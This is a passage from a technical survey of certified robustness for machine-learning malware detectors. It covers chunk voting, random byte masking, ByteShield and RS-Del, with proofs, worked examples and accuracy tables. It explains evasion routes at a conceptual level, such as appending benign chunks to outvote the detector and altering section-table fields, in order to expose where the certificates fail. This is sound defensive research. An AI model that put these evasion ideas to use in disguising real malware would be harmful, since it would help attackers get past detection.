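Alignment helps in the last example because the section table shows where the final section ends. If a file already has an overlay, where many installers keep their compressed contents, nothing marks where that overlay ends and the attacker's bytes begin. Gibert and colleagues describe padding for headers and sections but not for the overlay. Padding the overlay would not help, because the detector receives only the changed file, with the attacker's bytes already appended. One chunk can therefore contain both old overlay bytes and the attacker's, and the margin can again fall by D + 1.

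The same happens when an attacker extends an existing section, which the proof explicitly allows. Suppose that z is 4,096 and a program has two chunks, one containing the headers and the other a section of 1,536 bytes, and both vote malicious. The attacker adds 4,096 bytes to the end of the section. D is 2 and the margin is 2, so the condition holds. But the section now spans two chunks, both containing attacker bytes, so the attacker can win the vote 2 to 1.

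To add a new section, the attacker has to enter it in the section table and raise the section count in the PE header, so some header chunks change as well. These bytes are overwritten, so each changed chunk can reduce the margin by two votes, and the proof does not account for them. If h header chunks change, the margin can fall by ⌈p/z⌉ + 2h, while Theorem 2 allows for a fall of only ⌈p/z⌉ + 1. With two changed header chunks, the margin can fall by three more votes than the theorem allows for.

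At z = 512, this can change the result for a small program. Suppose it has two chunks of headers and two of code, and all four vote malicious. A new section of 1,536 bytes gives D = 4, so the program counts as certified. But if both header chunks flip and the three new chunks vote benign, the vote is 5 to 2 for benign. In practice, a few changed numbers will seldom flip a header chunk, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

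Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, introduced three attacks that show how far the theorems reach:

- Full DOS overwrites the DOS header and is an ordinary patch.
- Shift opens a gap before the first section. The proof allows payloads in this place, but again leaves out the changed offsets in the section table.
- Extend enlarges the DOS header and moves the headers behind it. The proof's list of permitted places does not include this one.

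Even so, alignment should limit the damage from Extend, the most effective attack against DRSM. Only the header chunks shift, so the votes from the section chunks don't change. A sound certificate would count every existing header chunk as lost and add the new chunks to that count.

The most serious gap is that an attacker can change the header fields used for alignment. The detector reads where each section starts and its size on disk from the PointerToRawData and SizeOfRawData fields in the section table. Changing these fields can move the chunk boundaries even when the sections' content stays the same. In the worst case, a patch of a few bytes changes most of the chunks, so Theorem 1 no longer holds as stated once the detector aligns sections.

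Many such edits would stop the program from running, because Windows uses the same fields to load it. But Windows and the detector may read those fields differently. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) modeled how the loaders of Windows XP, 7 and 10 and several analysis and antivirus tools read PE files. It found that they read the format differently and that there is no single correct way to read it. Microsoft's specification does not explain, for example, what should happen if a section breaks the file alignment rule. The study also found malware on VirusTotal that already exploited some of these differences.

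They did not study chunk voting, and nobody appears to have tried this attack on it. A detector with z = 512 could avoid most of the risk by ignoring the section table and cutting the file every 512 bytes. For files with the usual alignment, this would produce the same chunks as using the section table.

### Certified accuracy on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues tested their detectors on BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. They kept only files of up to 1 MB, which removed about half of the benign programs and a third of the malware. They sorted the rest by date, then trained the detectors on older programs and tested them on newer ones.

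The paper gives each attack's size as a percentage of the file because file sizes vary so much. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for MalConv with the smallest and largest chunks. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

| Size of the change | Patch, z = 512 | Patch, z = 4,096 | Added content, z = 512 | Added content, z = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36 | 91.96 | 95.83 | 94.30 |
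| 10% | 93.49 | 89.77 | 94.94 | 93.50 |
| 20% | 88.21 | 83.52 | 93.68 | 92.18 |
| 30% | 80.46 | 71.59 | 91.57 | 89.54 |
| 40% | 62.49 | 49.06 | 88.49 | 87.10 |
| 45% | 40.26 | 25.34 | – | – |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 85.57 | 83.62 |
| 80% | – | – | 65.08 | 58.11 |
| 90% | – | – | 43.06 | 32.04 |
| 100% | – | – | 0 | 0 |

At z = 512, certified accuracy is almost the same for a patch as for twice as much added content, as the two theorems predict. It is 88.21% for a 20% patch and 88.49% for a 40% addition, and 62.49% for a 40% patch and 65.08% for an 80% addition.

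The patch figures also show how lopsided the votes are. For a verdict to hold against a patch covering 10% of the file, the winning label must lead by about 20% of the chunks, or 60 votes to 40 out of 100. At z = 512, 93.49% of the test files are classified correctly by at least this margin. A 45% patch requires about 95 votes to 5, which 40.26% of the files still reach.

These sizes are large compared with what attackers need against an unprotected network. Demetrio and colleagues evaded most of the networks they attacked by changing roughly 2% of the input bytes.

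Both zeros in the table follow from the formulas and would appear for any detector of this kind. A patch half the size of the file covers half of the N chunks and may touch one more, so certifying against it requires a margin of at least N + 2, but even a unanimous vote gives only N. For added content as large as the file, D is N + 1, so a unanimous vote is not enough there either.

The exact zeros suggest that the percentages refer to the file's length after padding. With z = 4,096, a 3,072-byte program with headers and four small sections has five chunks after alignment. For a patch half the program's original size, D is 2 and the required margin is 4, so a unanimous vote would have certified it.

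The votes missing from the theorem probably change most of these results very little. In a 100 KB file at z = 512, one vote corresponds to 0.5% of the file. The missing votes matter more for short files, for large chunks and near the steep end of the curve, where certified accuracy falls by 22 points as the addition grows from 80% to 90%.

Large chunks leave small files with too few votes. Gibert and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-byte file, which has only three chunks at z = 4,096. A patch across one boundary can flip two of the three votes and change the majority. Even the smallest patch has D = 2 and requires a margin of 4, so no three-chunk file can receive a patch certificate. At z = 512, the same file has 20 chunks, and a unanimous vote certifies it against a patch of 4,608 bytes.

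The effect is visible with a 1% patch, the smallest attack size. Certified accuracy is 0.7 points below clean accuracy at z = 512 and 4.3 points below at z = 4,096, although clean accuracy is slightly higher at the larger z.

Certified accuracy does not consistently fall as chunks grow in Gibert and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it does. For a 10% patch, MalConv certifies 91.63% of the files with 2,048-byte chunks and 89.64% with 1,024-byte chunks. MalConvGCT, a later version of the network that adds information about the whole input, does best with 1,024-byte chunks, at 93.78%. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of the irregularity.

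### Adding as much content as the original file

Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat the vote with a payload about as large as the original file. When they injected varying amounts of benign code, detection dropped sharply once the payload reached 100% of the file's size.

This attack is easy because malware has no fixed size, and a 300 KB program that grows to 600 KB still runs as before. If all 600 of its original chunks vote malicious, adding 600 benign chunks produces a tie, and one more makes the verdict benign. If the original vote is 450 malicious to 150 benign, the attacker needs to add only 301 benign chunks, or about 150 KB.

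The attacker does not have to optimize these bytes. The network labels each chunk separately and without regard to its position, so a 512-byte block classified as benign gets the same vote wherever it appears, and the attacker can copy it 601 times. A defender could count identical chunks only once, but the attacker could then use different blocks from a benign program.

Gibert and colleagues point out that the vote forces attackers to add a lot of content, whereas a few hundred bytes can be enough against an unprotected network. This helps against attacks that have to stay small, but less against attackers who can add megabytes, as Ponte and colleagues did in some of their attacks. On their robustness scale from 0 to 1, MalConv scored 0.18 without a vote and 0.11 with a vote over fixed-size chunks. A network that reads only the first 100 KB of a file fell from 0.79 to 0.58. They suspect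 that the injected sections filled many chunks with benign content, and that these chunks outvoted the malicious ones. They had built these attacks against other detectors, so attacks designed to beat the vote might work even better.

Some malware has this advantage from the start because, as Gibert and colleagues note, most of its code may be benign. If someone hides 50 KB of malicious code in a legitimate 1 MB program, about 95% of the chunks come from the legitimate program. The network would have to label many of these legitimate chunks malicious for the vote to classify the file as malware.

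## Random byte masking: a certificate for overwritten bytes only

Chunk voting guarantees nothing against an attacker who overwrites one byte in every chunk. Random masking instead hides a random selection of the file's bytes in each partial copy. Its certificate is a Hamming radius, the number of bytes an attacker can overwrite anywhere in the file without changing the label.

The method comes from image classification, where it is called randomized ablation. Levine and Feizi developed it in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), before they turned to square patches. They tested it on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with only a few randomly chosen pixels visible in each copy. With 45 visible pixels, the smoothed classifier labeled 96.72% of test images correctly, and for at least half of them it certified the correct label against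 any change to eight pixels. With 100 visible pixels, accuracy rose to 98.75%, but the median certified radius fell to four pixels because an attacked pixel was visible more often. With only five visible pixels, accuracy was 32.32%.

The network has to distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones, so Levine and Feizi gave hidden pixels a code that no real color uses. A competing method replaced them with random colors, which the network could not distinguish from real ones. Its median radius on the same digits was four pixels, compared with eight for Levine and Feizi's method.

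### How many votes an overwritten byte can change

Suppose the detector hides each byte independently with probability p_ab, the masking rate, and an attacker overwrites r bytes. The proof compares the original file x and the changed file x′ under the same mask:

1. The mask hides all r overwritten bytes with probability p_ab^r.
2. If it does, the two masked copies are identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label.
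3. If at least one overwritten byte stays visible, the label may change. This happens with probability 1 − p_ab^r.

In the worst case, every copy with a visible overwritten byte switches from the winning label to the other one. The winning label's share of the vote therefore satisfies

p_y(x′) ≥ p_y(x) − (1 − p_ab^r),

and the verdict is safe as long as the right-hand side is above one half.

Suppose the masking rate is 99% and the detector labels 3,800 of 4,000 masked copies of a malicious file (95%) as malicious. With α = 0.05, the lower confidence bound on the true share is about 94.4%. If the attacker overwrites 58 bytes, the mask hides all of them in 0.99^58 = 55.8% of copies, so the label can change in at most 44.2%. At least 50.2% are therefore still labeled malicious. With 59 overwritten bytes, the guaranteed share drops to 49.7%, which is less than a majority, so the certified radius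 is 58 bytes.

The formula for the radius does not include the file's length, so the radius is 58 bytes whether the file has 10,000 bytes or a million. It also doesn't matter whether the 58 bytes are adjacent. DRSM can certify a patch of many kilobytes because a long patch touches few chunks, but with random byte masking each additional byte has its own chance of being visible.

Even a unanimous vote has a limit, which depends only on the masking rate:

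| Masking rate | Share of copies that show a given byte | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 6 |
| 99% | 1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 692 |

A useful radius therefore requires the base classifier to judge a program from 1% of its bytes or less.

Levine and Feizi keep a fixed number of positions instead of deciding about each one separately. If k of d positions stay visible, the largest possible loss of vote share is

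Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of masks that avoid all r changed positions, and the rest of the proof is the same.

### RS-Abn, the certified baseline for executables

Huang and colleagues adapted this method to malware as a baseline for their own deletion scheme. Their version, RS-Abn, uses MalConv as the base classifier and replaces each hidden byte with a special null value, separate from the 256 ordinary byte values. Because programs vary so much in length, it keeps a fixed fraction of each file visible instead of a fixed number of bytes.

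On the Sleipnir2 test set, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy than RS-Abn at every radius in three settings, each with RS-Abn's masking rate equal to RS-Del's deletion rate. This was true even though the comparison counted only overwritten bytes, the one kind of edit that RS-Abn covers.

Huang and colleagues partly explain this in their appendix on randomized ablation. They prove that if both schemes use the same rate and reach the same vote share, the bound for deletion is at least as good as the bound for masking. For deletion, the share of unaffected copies is p^r, as derived above. For RS-Abn, it is C(d − r, k) / C(d, k), which is never larger than p^r. The difference arises because RS-Abn leaves a fixed number of bytes visible. A version that masked each byte independently would have the same bound as deletion.

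This difference is tiny for files of realistic size. In a 10,000-byte file with 100 visible bytes, the unaffected share for 58 overwritten bytes is 55.73%, against 55.83% under independent masking. The radius in the example above would still be 58. RS-Abn's lower curves must therefore come mainly from the votes, meaning its base classifier does worse on masked copies than RS-Del's does on shortened ones.

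The training results support the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues found that the network learned more slowly from masked files and ended with a higher loss. The null value fills most of each input and dominates the updates to the embedding layer, so they had to limit the size of those updates. At a rate of 95%, RS-Abn needed about 90 passes through the training data and RS-Del needed about 50.

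MalConv's filters may add to the problem. Each filter covers 500 positions, and at a masking rate of 99% only about five of them hold unmasked bytes. Deleting bytes instead of masking them closes the gaps, so each filter covers 500 surviving bytes.

Huang and colleagues note that RS-Abn's certificate is tight, meaning nobody can prove a larger Hamming radius from the vote share alone without changing how the scheme masks bytes. A larger radius requires more lopsided votes, a higher masking rate or more knowledge of the base classifier.

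### A practical defense that masks 20% of the bytes

*Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) uses masking without computing a certificate. Its detector makes 100 copies of a file, hides each byte in each copy independently with a probability of 20%, and returns the majority of MalConv's labels for the copies. It replaces hidden bytes with the padding symbol, which the embedding layer turns into eight zeros. The training files are randomly masked in the same way.

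They used the same selection of BODMAS programs, split by date, as in their chunk-voting experiments. Validation accuracy varied little across masking rates from 10% to 50%, ranging from 97.43% to 98.08%, and they chose 20% because it scored highest. On the test set, the masked detector was 97.61% accurate, compared with 98.03% for MalConv alone, but it detected more of the malware than MalConv did in every attack they ran.

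None of this is a certificate. At a masking rate of 20%, an overwritten byte is visible in 80% of the copies. Even if the detector labels every copy of the original file malicious, the proof guarantees only a 20% malicious vote after one byte changes. The certified radius is therefore zero for every file, however many copies the defender draws.

The other masking rates they tried would not have helped. At 50%, a unanimous vote guarantees exactly half of the votes after one byte is changed, and a finite sample can never establish that the true vote is unanimous. Lowering the share of votes needed for a malware verdict gains very little. If 1% of the copies were enough, a unanimous malware verdict at the 20% rate would survive two overwritten bytes, which are both hidden in 4% of copies, but not three, which are all hidden in only 0.8%.

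Even with a radius of zero, the detector may withstand a one-byte change. The proof has to allow for a base classifier that changes its label whenever it sees a changed byte, and MalConv is rarely that sensitive. Gibert and colleagues suggest that random masking acts as regularization, training the network to ignore small variations irrelevant to the label. Masking also damages the attacker's payload, since each copy hides a different fifth of it. These effects can make attacks harder, but they have to be measured separately for each attack.

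Ponte and colleagues classify smoothing defenses of this kind as "certifiable", which can mislead because the term describes the voting method and not the setting. The setting also matters for detectors that use expert features. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, hide 20% of the feature groups in each copy, add random noise to some of the remaining features, and report a certified radius. Masking 20% of the groups cannot support a majority certificate by itself, because a change to one group is visible in 80% of the copies.

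### Why one inserted byte defeats the proof

The proof requires the two files to agree wherever the mask leaves a byte visible, so it fails when an insertion or deletion shifts the later bytes.

Suppose the mask leaves only positions 3 and 7 visible in the ten-byte file from the first section. In the original file, those bytes are 30 and 70. After the attacker inserts FF in the second position, the same mask shows 20 and 60. The two masked copies differ even though the mask hides the inserted byte.

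If the detector keeps the full length of each file, no masked copy of the longer file can match a masked copy of the original, so the proof gives no guarantee. If it cuts both files to ten bytes, they differ in nine positions. At a masking rate of 90%, all nine are masked in only 38.7% of copies, too few to protect even a unanimous vote. In a larger file, where one insertion might change 90,000 positions, a masking rate of 99.9% would mask all of them in fewer than one copy in 10^39.

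Deleting bytes instead of masking them removes this dependence on position. A copy that keeps only 30 and 70 is the same two-byte sequence whether or not the attacker inserted FF, and RS-Del's certificate relies on this.

Appended bytes are a partial exception. Gibert and colleagues' masking defense uses the same symbol for hidden bytes and for the padding after the end of a short file. If the mask hides all the appended bytes, the masked copy looks the same as a masked copy of the original. At a high enough masking rate, the proof would cover r appended bytes as it covers r overwritten ones, if the longer file still fits the input. But even at a 99.9% masking rate, the limit is 692 bytes, and attackers can append megabytes.

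### ByteShield: one long mask that moves through the file

*ByteShield* (Gibert and Manya, 2025) masks a single long stretch of the file instead of scattered bytes. The mask covers 10% to 50% of the file and moves from start to end in steps of 1%, 2% or 5%. A 50% mask with 1% steps produces about 50 masked copies of the file. Labeling a file involves no randomness.

ByteShield also uses a different voting rule, which labels a file malicious if at least T copies look malicious, where T is usually 2 or 3. The threshold is low because an attacker's payload may fool the network in most copies, but a few copies hide the payload and reveal the malware. Attackers have little reason to make a benign program look malicious, so ByteShield treats disagreement among the copies as evidence of an attack.

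Such a low threshold works only if the network rarely mistakes a partly hidden benign program for malware. With a 50% mask and T = 1, an ordinary MalConv network raised false alarms on 15.24% of benign EMBER files. Training on masked files reduced the rate to 2.39%. With T = 2 and 1% steps, ByteShield's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 0.9862, about the same as undefended MalConv's 0.9855.

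Gibert and Manya then attacked 500 malicious files by adding payloads of 10% to 100% of the original file size. The payloads started as benign content, and the attack used up to 3,000 queries to improve them. MalConv's detection rate fell from 98% to around 20% with the smallest payload. ByteShield with a mask of 40% or 50% did better than RS-Del and chunk voting. The largest payload doubles the file size and so makes up half of the resulting file, which is the most that a 50% mask can hide, but attackers can add larger payloads.

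ByteShield has no certificate. Gibert and Manya argue that if the mask were at least as long as the payload and stopped at every byte position, one masked copy of the file would hide the whole payload. They acknowledge that real attacks can split the payload over several places and that the mask moves in steps, which leave gaps between its positions.

The argument also has a gap that finer steps would not close. It shows that the payload cannot influence one of the copies, but not that the network labels this copy malicious. An injected payload makes the file longer, so the copy that hides it contains the original program plus a block of padding symbols. The detector never labeled that copy when it examined the original file, and its votes on the original file's copies do not determine how it would label this one.

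A certificate would be possible for a single patch that leaves the file length unchanged. Suppose a program has 1,000,000 bytes, the mask covers 500,000 and moves in steps of 10,000, and the last mask position reaches the end of the file. Any patch of up to 490,000 bytes then fits entirely under at least one mask position, and the copy masked there is the same as before the attack. If every masked copy of the original file was labeled malicious and T = 1, the patched file must still be classified as malware.

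With T = 2, this guarantee fails at the ends of the file. Only the last mask position covers the final byte, so a patch covering that byte stays partly visible in all the other copies. Appended payloads also end at the final byte, and the next-to-last mask position leaves the attacker 1% of the file, or about 10,000 bytes in a program of this size.

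## RS-Del: how random deletion certifies edit distance

RS-Del deletes random bytes instead of masking them, so a partial copy does not show where its bytes were in the original file. Huang and colleagues released the first version in January 2023 and published the final one at NeurIPS that year. The certificate covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and overwritten bytes, anywhere in the file, up to a total number of edits that depends mainly on the deletion rate.

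### Delete, classify and vote

RS-Del labels a file in five steps:

1. Delete each byte independently with probability p_del, the deletion rate.
2. Close the gaps, so that the surviving bytes form a shorter sequence in their original order.
3. Have the base classifier, a MalConv network, label this sequence.
4. Repeat with new random deletions and compute the share of copies labeled malicious.
5. Label the file malicious if this share reaches a threshold, normally one half.

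At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a 1 MB file shrinks to about 5,200 bytes on average and a 10 KB file to about 51. Almost none of these shortened files would run. This doesn't matter for a static detector, but as Huang and colleagues point out, it means the method can't be used with detectors that execute the file.

RS-Del trains the network on files shortened by the same random deletion, but always keeps at least 500 bytes, the width of one MalConv filter. Certification cannot use this minimum because the proof requires every byte to have the same independent chance of deletion.

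### Why deletion covers insertions and substitutions

The attacker can insert, delete and overwrite bytes, while the defender only deletes them. The ten-byte file from the first section (10 20 30 ... A0) shows why deletion is enough.

If an attacker inserts FF after the first byte, the changed file can still produce every copy that the original can, as it did with 30 70. The random deletion just has to remove FF as well.

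If the attacker instead overwrites 20 with FF, the two files still share the other nine bytes in the same order. Every copy of the original that has lost 20 matches a copy of the changed file that has lost FF. If the attacker deletes 20, every copy of the shorter file is also a possible copy of the original.

In each case the two files have a long common subsequence, meaning bytes that occur in both files in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Deletion often reduces both files to part of that subsequence. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that a smoothing method for edit distance must be able to change a file's length, because the files it compares differ in length. The paper adds that a method could also insert or substitute bytes at random, but that deletion alone creates enough overlap for a certificate.

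### Why the usual proof is out of reach

Proofs for randomized smoothing usually rely on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) summarize the method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* The defender knows only the winning label's share of the vote on the original file, so the proof has to allow for the worst base classifier that would produce this share. That classifier does the most damage by misclassifying copies that are much more likely to come from the changed file than from the original. It can be found by ranking all possible copies by the ratio of their probability under the changed file to their probability under the original.

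The ranking is easy for the Gaussian noise that is common in image classification, because the ratio depends only on how far a noisy copy lies along the line between the two images. Deletion offers no such shortcut. The probability that a file x produces a copy z is

N(x, z) · p_del^(|x| − |z|) · (1 − p_del)^|z|,

where |x| and |z| are the lengths and N(x, z) is the number of ways to pick the bytes of z out of x in order. The file 00 00 41, for example, can produce the copy 00 41 in two ways, by losing either of its zeros.

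N(x, z) depends on the exact contents of the file and the copy. It can be calculated for one copy, but the proof would need the ratios for a huge number of copies, and for every changed file within the certified distance. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues explain that they cannot rank copies by likelihood because many different deletions can produce the same copy. Such ranking does work for unordered sets of points, where the edit distance depends only on the sizes of the sets and their overlap.

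### Matching copies through the longest common subsequence

Huang and colleagues therefore settle for a bound that may be looser than necessary. Their proof relies only on copies that the two files are certain to share and assumes the worst case for all others.

Let x be the original file, x′ the changed file and z* their longest common subsequence. Let R be the number of bytes removed from x to get z*, and A the number then added to get x′. An overwritten byte counts once in R and once in A.

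Lemma 4 of the paper pairs up copies of the two files. If we keep some of the bytes in z*, for instance its second and sixth, and delete everything else, both files shrink to the same copy, so the base classifier gives both the same label. The same number of bytes survive in both cases, but A − R more bytes must be deleted from x′. Producing the copy this way is therefore p_del^(A − R) times as likely from x′ as from x.

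In the ten-byte example with FF inserted, A is 1 and R is 0. At a deletion rate of 90%, the original shrinks to 30 70 with probability 0.9^8 × 0.1^2, or 0.43%. For the changed file, the probability is 0.9 times that, or 0.39%.

Theorem 5 uses these pairs to bound the vote on the changed file. Let μ be the winning label's share of the vote on x.

1. Random deletion removes all R bytes of x outside z* with probability p_del^R. These copies have partners among the copies of x′. The others, a share of 1 − p_del^R, have none.
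2. Even if every copy without a partner votes for the winning label, the copies with partners must supply the rest of its share, which is at least μ − (1 − p_del^R).
3. The partners cast the same votes on x′, but their probability changes by the factor p_del^(A − R). In the worst case, every other copy of x′ votes for the other label.

The winning label's share on the changed file is therefore

p_y(x′) ≥ p_del^(A − R) · (μ − 1 + p_del^R).

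(Two lines in the paper's appendix have a minus sign before the last power, but the theorem itself has the correct plus.)

If no byte value occurs twice in the original and the attacker adds only new values, the files have no other copies in common, and no better bound can be proved from the vote share alone. Real programs repeat bytes constantly, which creates further overlap that the proof does not count. For example, if one more zero is inserted into a file of 1,000 zeros, the copies of the two files differ only in length. At a deletion rate of 99%, this insertion can shift the vote by at most about 0.13 percentage points, while Theorem 5 allows for a loss of up to one percentage point.

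In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues start from the same pairs but find the worst base classifier by solving a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limited budget. For a fixed deletion rate, their bound is that of Theorem 5 minus a term usually below 10^−7.

### The certified radius

With r edits, an attacker can remove at most r of the original bytes and add at most r new ones. To find the worst combination, it helps to rewrite the bound as

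p_del^A · (1 − (1 − μ) / p_del^R).

As long as the expression in brackets is positive, the bound falls when either A or R grows. The worst case is A = R = r, which the attacker reaches by overwriting r bytes. The guaranteed share is then

μ − 1 + p_del^r.

The label is safe if this is at least ν, the share that the label needs to win. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del⌋,

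where the brackets mean rounding down.

With the vote from the masking example (a lower confidence bound of about 94.4%) and a deletion rate of 99%, RS-Del's certified radius is log(0.556) / log(0.99) = 58.4, rounded down to 58 bytes. Masking had the same radius but covered only overwritten bytes, while RS-Del covers any mixture of up to 58 insertions, deletions and substitutions. Huang and colleagues calculated that a radius of 128 bytes around a 10 KB file covers more than 10^606 files.

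The certificate also covers some changes beyond the stated edit distance. Theorem 5 limits how many bytes are removed and how many are added, but the bytes don't have to be added where others were removed. A radius of 58 therefore protects against moving a 58-byte block elsewhere, although this can take up to 116 single-byte edits.

For the same reason, the certificate also works with a fixed input length. Huang and colleagues cut off files at 2 MB. If an attacker inserts 58 bytes at the front of a longer file, 58 of the original bytes move past the cutoff, so A and R are both 58 and the guarantee still holds. The same insertion would void the guarantees of DRSM and random masking.

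### A ceiling set by the deletion rate

The best possible vote is unanimous, with μ = 1. If the threshold is one half, the radius is then

r = ⌊log(1/2) / log p_del⌋.

This ceiling is the same as for masking at an equal rate. It is 22 bytes at a deletion rate of 97%, 68 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. Neither a better base classifier nor a larger sample can raise it, but a better classifier can bring more files close to it.

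With a threshold of one half, the largest edit distance RS-Del can certify is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p_del), so doubling it means keeping half as many bytes. To certify against a single inserted block of 4,096 bytes, RS-Del could keep only about 177 bytes of a 1 MB program on average, and the base classifier would have to label almost every such remainder correctly.

### Attackers who only insert or only delete

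Theorem 5 also gives separate radii for attackers who can make fewer kinds of edits. R is 0 and A is r if they can only insert bytes, while A is 0 and R is r if they can only delete them. The last two columns of the table show the radius in bytes at a deletion rate of 99% and a threshold of one half, first for a vote share of 94.4% and then for a unanimous vote.

| Attacker's edits | Guaranteed share after r edits | Certified radius, before rounding down | μ = 94.4% | μ = 100% |
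|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture | μ − 1 + p_del^r | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del | 58 | 68 |
| Insertions only | μ · p_del^r | log(ν / μ) / log p_del | 63 | 68 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − μ) / p_del^r | log((1 − μ) / (1 − ν)) / log p_del | 217 | no limit |

The certificate has the same upper limit against an attacker who only inserts bytes as against one who can make any edit. After 69 insertions at a deletion rate of 99%, more than half of the copies contain at least one of the attacker's bytes, and the base classifier could label all of those benign.

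Deletions do less damage because every possible copy of a shortened program is also a possible copy of the original. If the base classifier labels all of the original's copies malicious, deletions cannot change the verdict. If 5.6% of the votes are benign, the attacker can make the copies that received those votes more likely by deleting bytes they do not contain, but raising the benign share to one half takes at least 218 deletions. This larger radius has limited practical value, since published attacks on executables mostly add or overwrite bytes.

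Huang and colleagues also list radii for restricted sets of edits, but the labels are easy to misread. These radii follow from Corollary 6, which counts the edits that turn the attacked file back into the original, so an attacker's insertion is labeled a deletion and vice versa. Elsewhere in the paper, they count edits from the original to the attacked file, as most readers would.

Reading the labels in that more natural direction would give a radius of 217 instead of 63 against an attacker who only inserts bytes. This cannot be right for a certificate on the original file, because after 217 insertions only 11% of the copies avoid all the new bytes. *AdaptDel* avoids the confusion by writing the distance with an arrow from the original to the changed file. Certificates for the full edit distance are unaffected because that distance is the same in both directions.

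The corollary's direction does suit a defender checking a file that may already have been attacked. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that a deployed defense receives such files, so it needs to know whether the label was the same before the attack. Deleting the inserted bytes would recover the original file, so the deletion radius applies. If the defender certifies the received file with a vote share of 94.4%, inserting up to 217 bytes cannot have changed the label.

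### Estimating the vote from a sample

In practice, μ has to be estimated from a sample. Huang and colleagues choose the label from 1,000 copies and compute a lower confidence bound on its share from 4,000 new ones, with α = 0.05. They abstain if this bound is below ν and otherwise use it in place of μ in the radius formula.

The second sample has to be new because reusing the first would bias the estimate toward whichever label happened to do well in it. Using a lower bound for μ is safe because the guaranteed share rises with μ for every kind of edit, so a bound below the true share can shorten the radius but not lengthen it.

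*RS-Del* leaves the choice of confidence bound open. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the true share at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have probability α. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), or 99.925% for 4,000 copies at α = 0.05.

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, that small shortfall reduces the radius from 138 bytes to 137. Reaching 138 would take 4,226 unanimous copies. Extra sampling gains very little when the vote is this lopsided, since 1,000 unanimous copies already support a radius of 137 and 100 support 126.

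Sample size matters more when the vote is close. With a threshold of one half, the chosen label needs at least 2,053 of the 4,000 votes, or 51.3%. With 2,052 votes, the procedure abstains even though the label has a majority in the sample.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids this uncertainty and computes a radius for the network itself in a single run, whereas RS-Del's certificates are probabilistic and apply only to the smoothed classifier. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues counter that this kind of certificate is limited to convolutional networks and has produced lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees than smoothing.

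### A lower threshold for malware

Since attackers rarely want benign files to look malicious, RS-Del can give malware a larger radius and benign files a smaller one. If the detector labels a file malicious when at least 5% of its copies look malicious, an attacker has to push that share below 5% instead of below 50%. A benign verdict then requires more than 95% of the copies to look benign.

In the radius formula, ν is 0.05 for a malicious verdict and 0.95 for a benign one. The table shows the ceilings for several thresholds at a deletion rate of 99.5%:

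| Share of malicious votes needed for a malware verdict | Largest radius for malware | Largest radius for benign files |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 25% | 276 bytes | 57 bytes |
| 10% | 459 bytes | 21 bytes |
| 5% | 597 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 918 bytes | 2 bytes |

Lowering this threshold alone would cause more false alarms. Huang and colleagues therefore adjust the score at which the base classifier calls a single copy malicious, so that the whole detector still raises false alarms on 0.5% of benign files. A stricter base classifier labels fewer copies malicious, which can lower μ and offset part of the gain.

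The vote also limits how much a lower threshold can increase the radius, because 1 + ν − μ stays above 1 − μ however small ν becomes. With a malicious share of 94.4% and a deletion rate of 99%, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the radius from 58 to 184 bytes. At a 1% threshold the radius is 270 bytes, and no threshold can raise it above 286.

Insertions have no such limit, because the formula for them depends on the ratio of ν to μ. With the same vote and a threshold of 1%, the detector is certified against 452 inserted bytes. A low threshold therefore helps most against attackers who add content without changing the original bytes.

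The two-label case keeps these formulas simple. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a deletion certificate for text classifiers that choose among more than two labels.

### Counting edits by machine instruction

The proof does not require the elements of the sequence to be bytes. Huang and colleagues also test a version that deletes whole machine instructions, using the disassembler Ghidra to find where each instruction begins and ends. Bytes that do not belong to an instruction, such as those in the headers, remain separate elements.

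One of their examples is a common way to begin a function:

| Instruction | Bytes |
|---|---|
| push ebp | 1 |
| mov ebp, esp | 2 |
| sub esp, 5Ch | 3 |

If a piece of code has three instructions that take up six bytes, the byte version of RS-Del treats it as six elements and may delete only part of an instruction. The instruction version treats it as three elements and keeps or deletes each instruction whole. Replacing all three instructions can take six edits in the byte version but takes only three in the instruction version.

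The radius formulas stay the same, with instructions in place of bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the radius is at most 138 elements. An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, so 138 replaced instructions can amount to many more than 138 bytes. Counting instructions is therefore an advantage against attacks that rewrite code, but not against appended data or changed header fields, where each byte still counts separately.

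The count also depends on how Ghidra divides the changed file into instructions. Because x86 instructions vary in length, overwriting one byte can change where the next few instructions begin, so a single byte edit may count as several instruction edits. An attacker might also change a header field or add misleading code so that Ghidra no longer recognizes a large block as instructions. The certificate would still be correct for the sequences Ghidra produces, but a change of a few bytes could then exceed the certified radius.

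## RS-Del on Windows malware: measured radii and later versions

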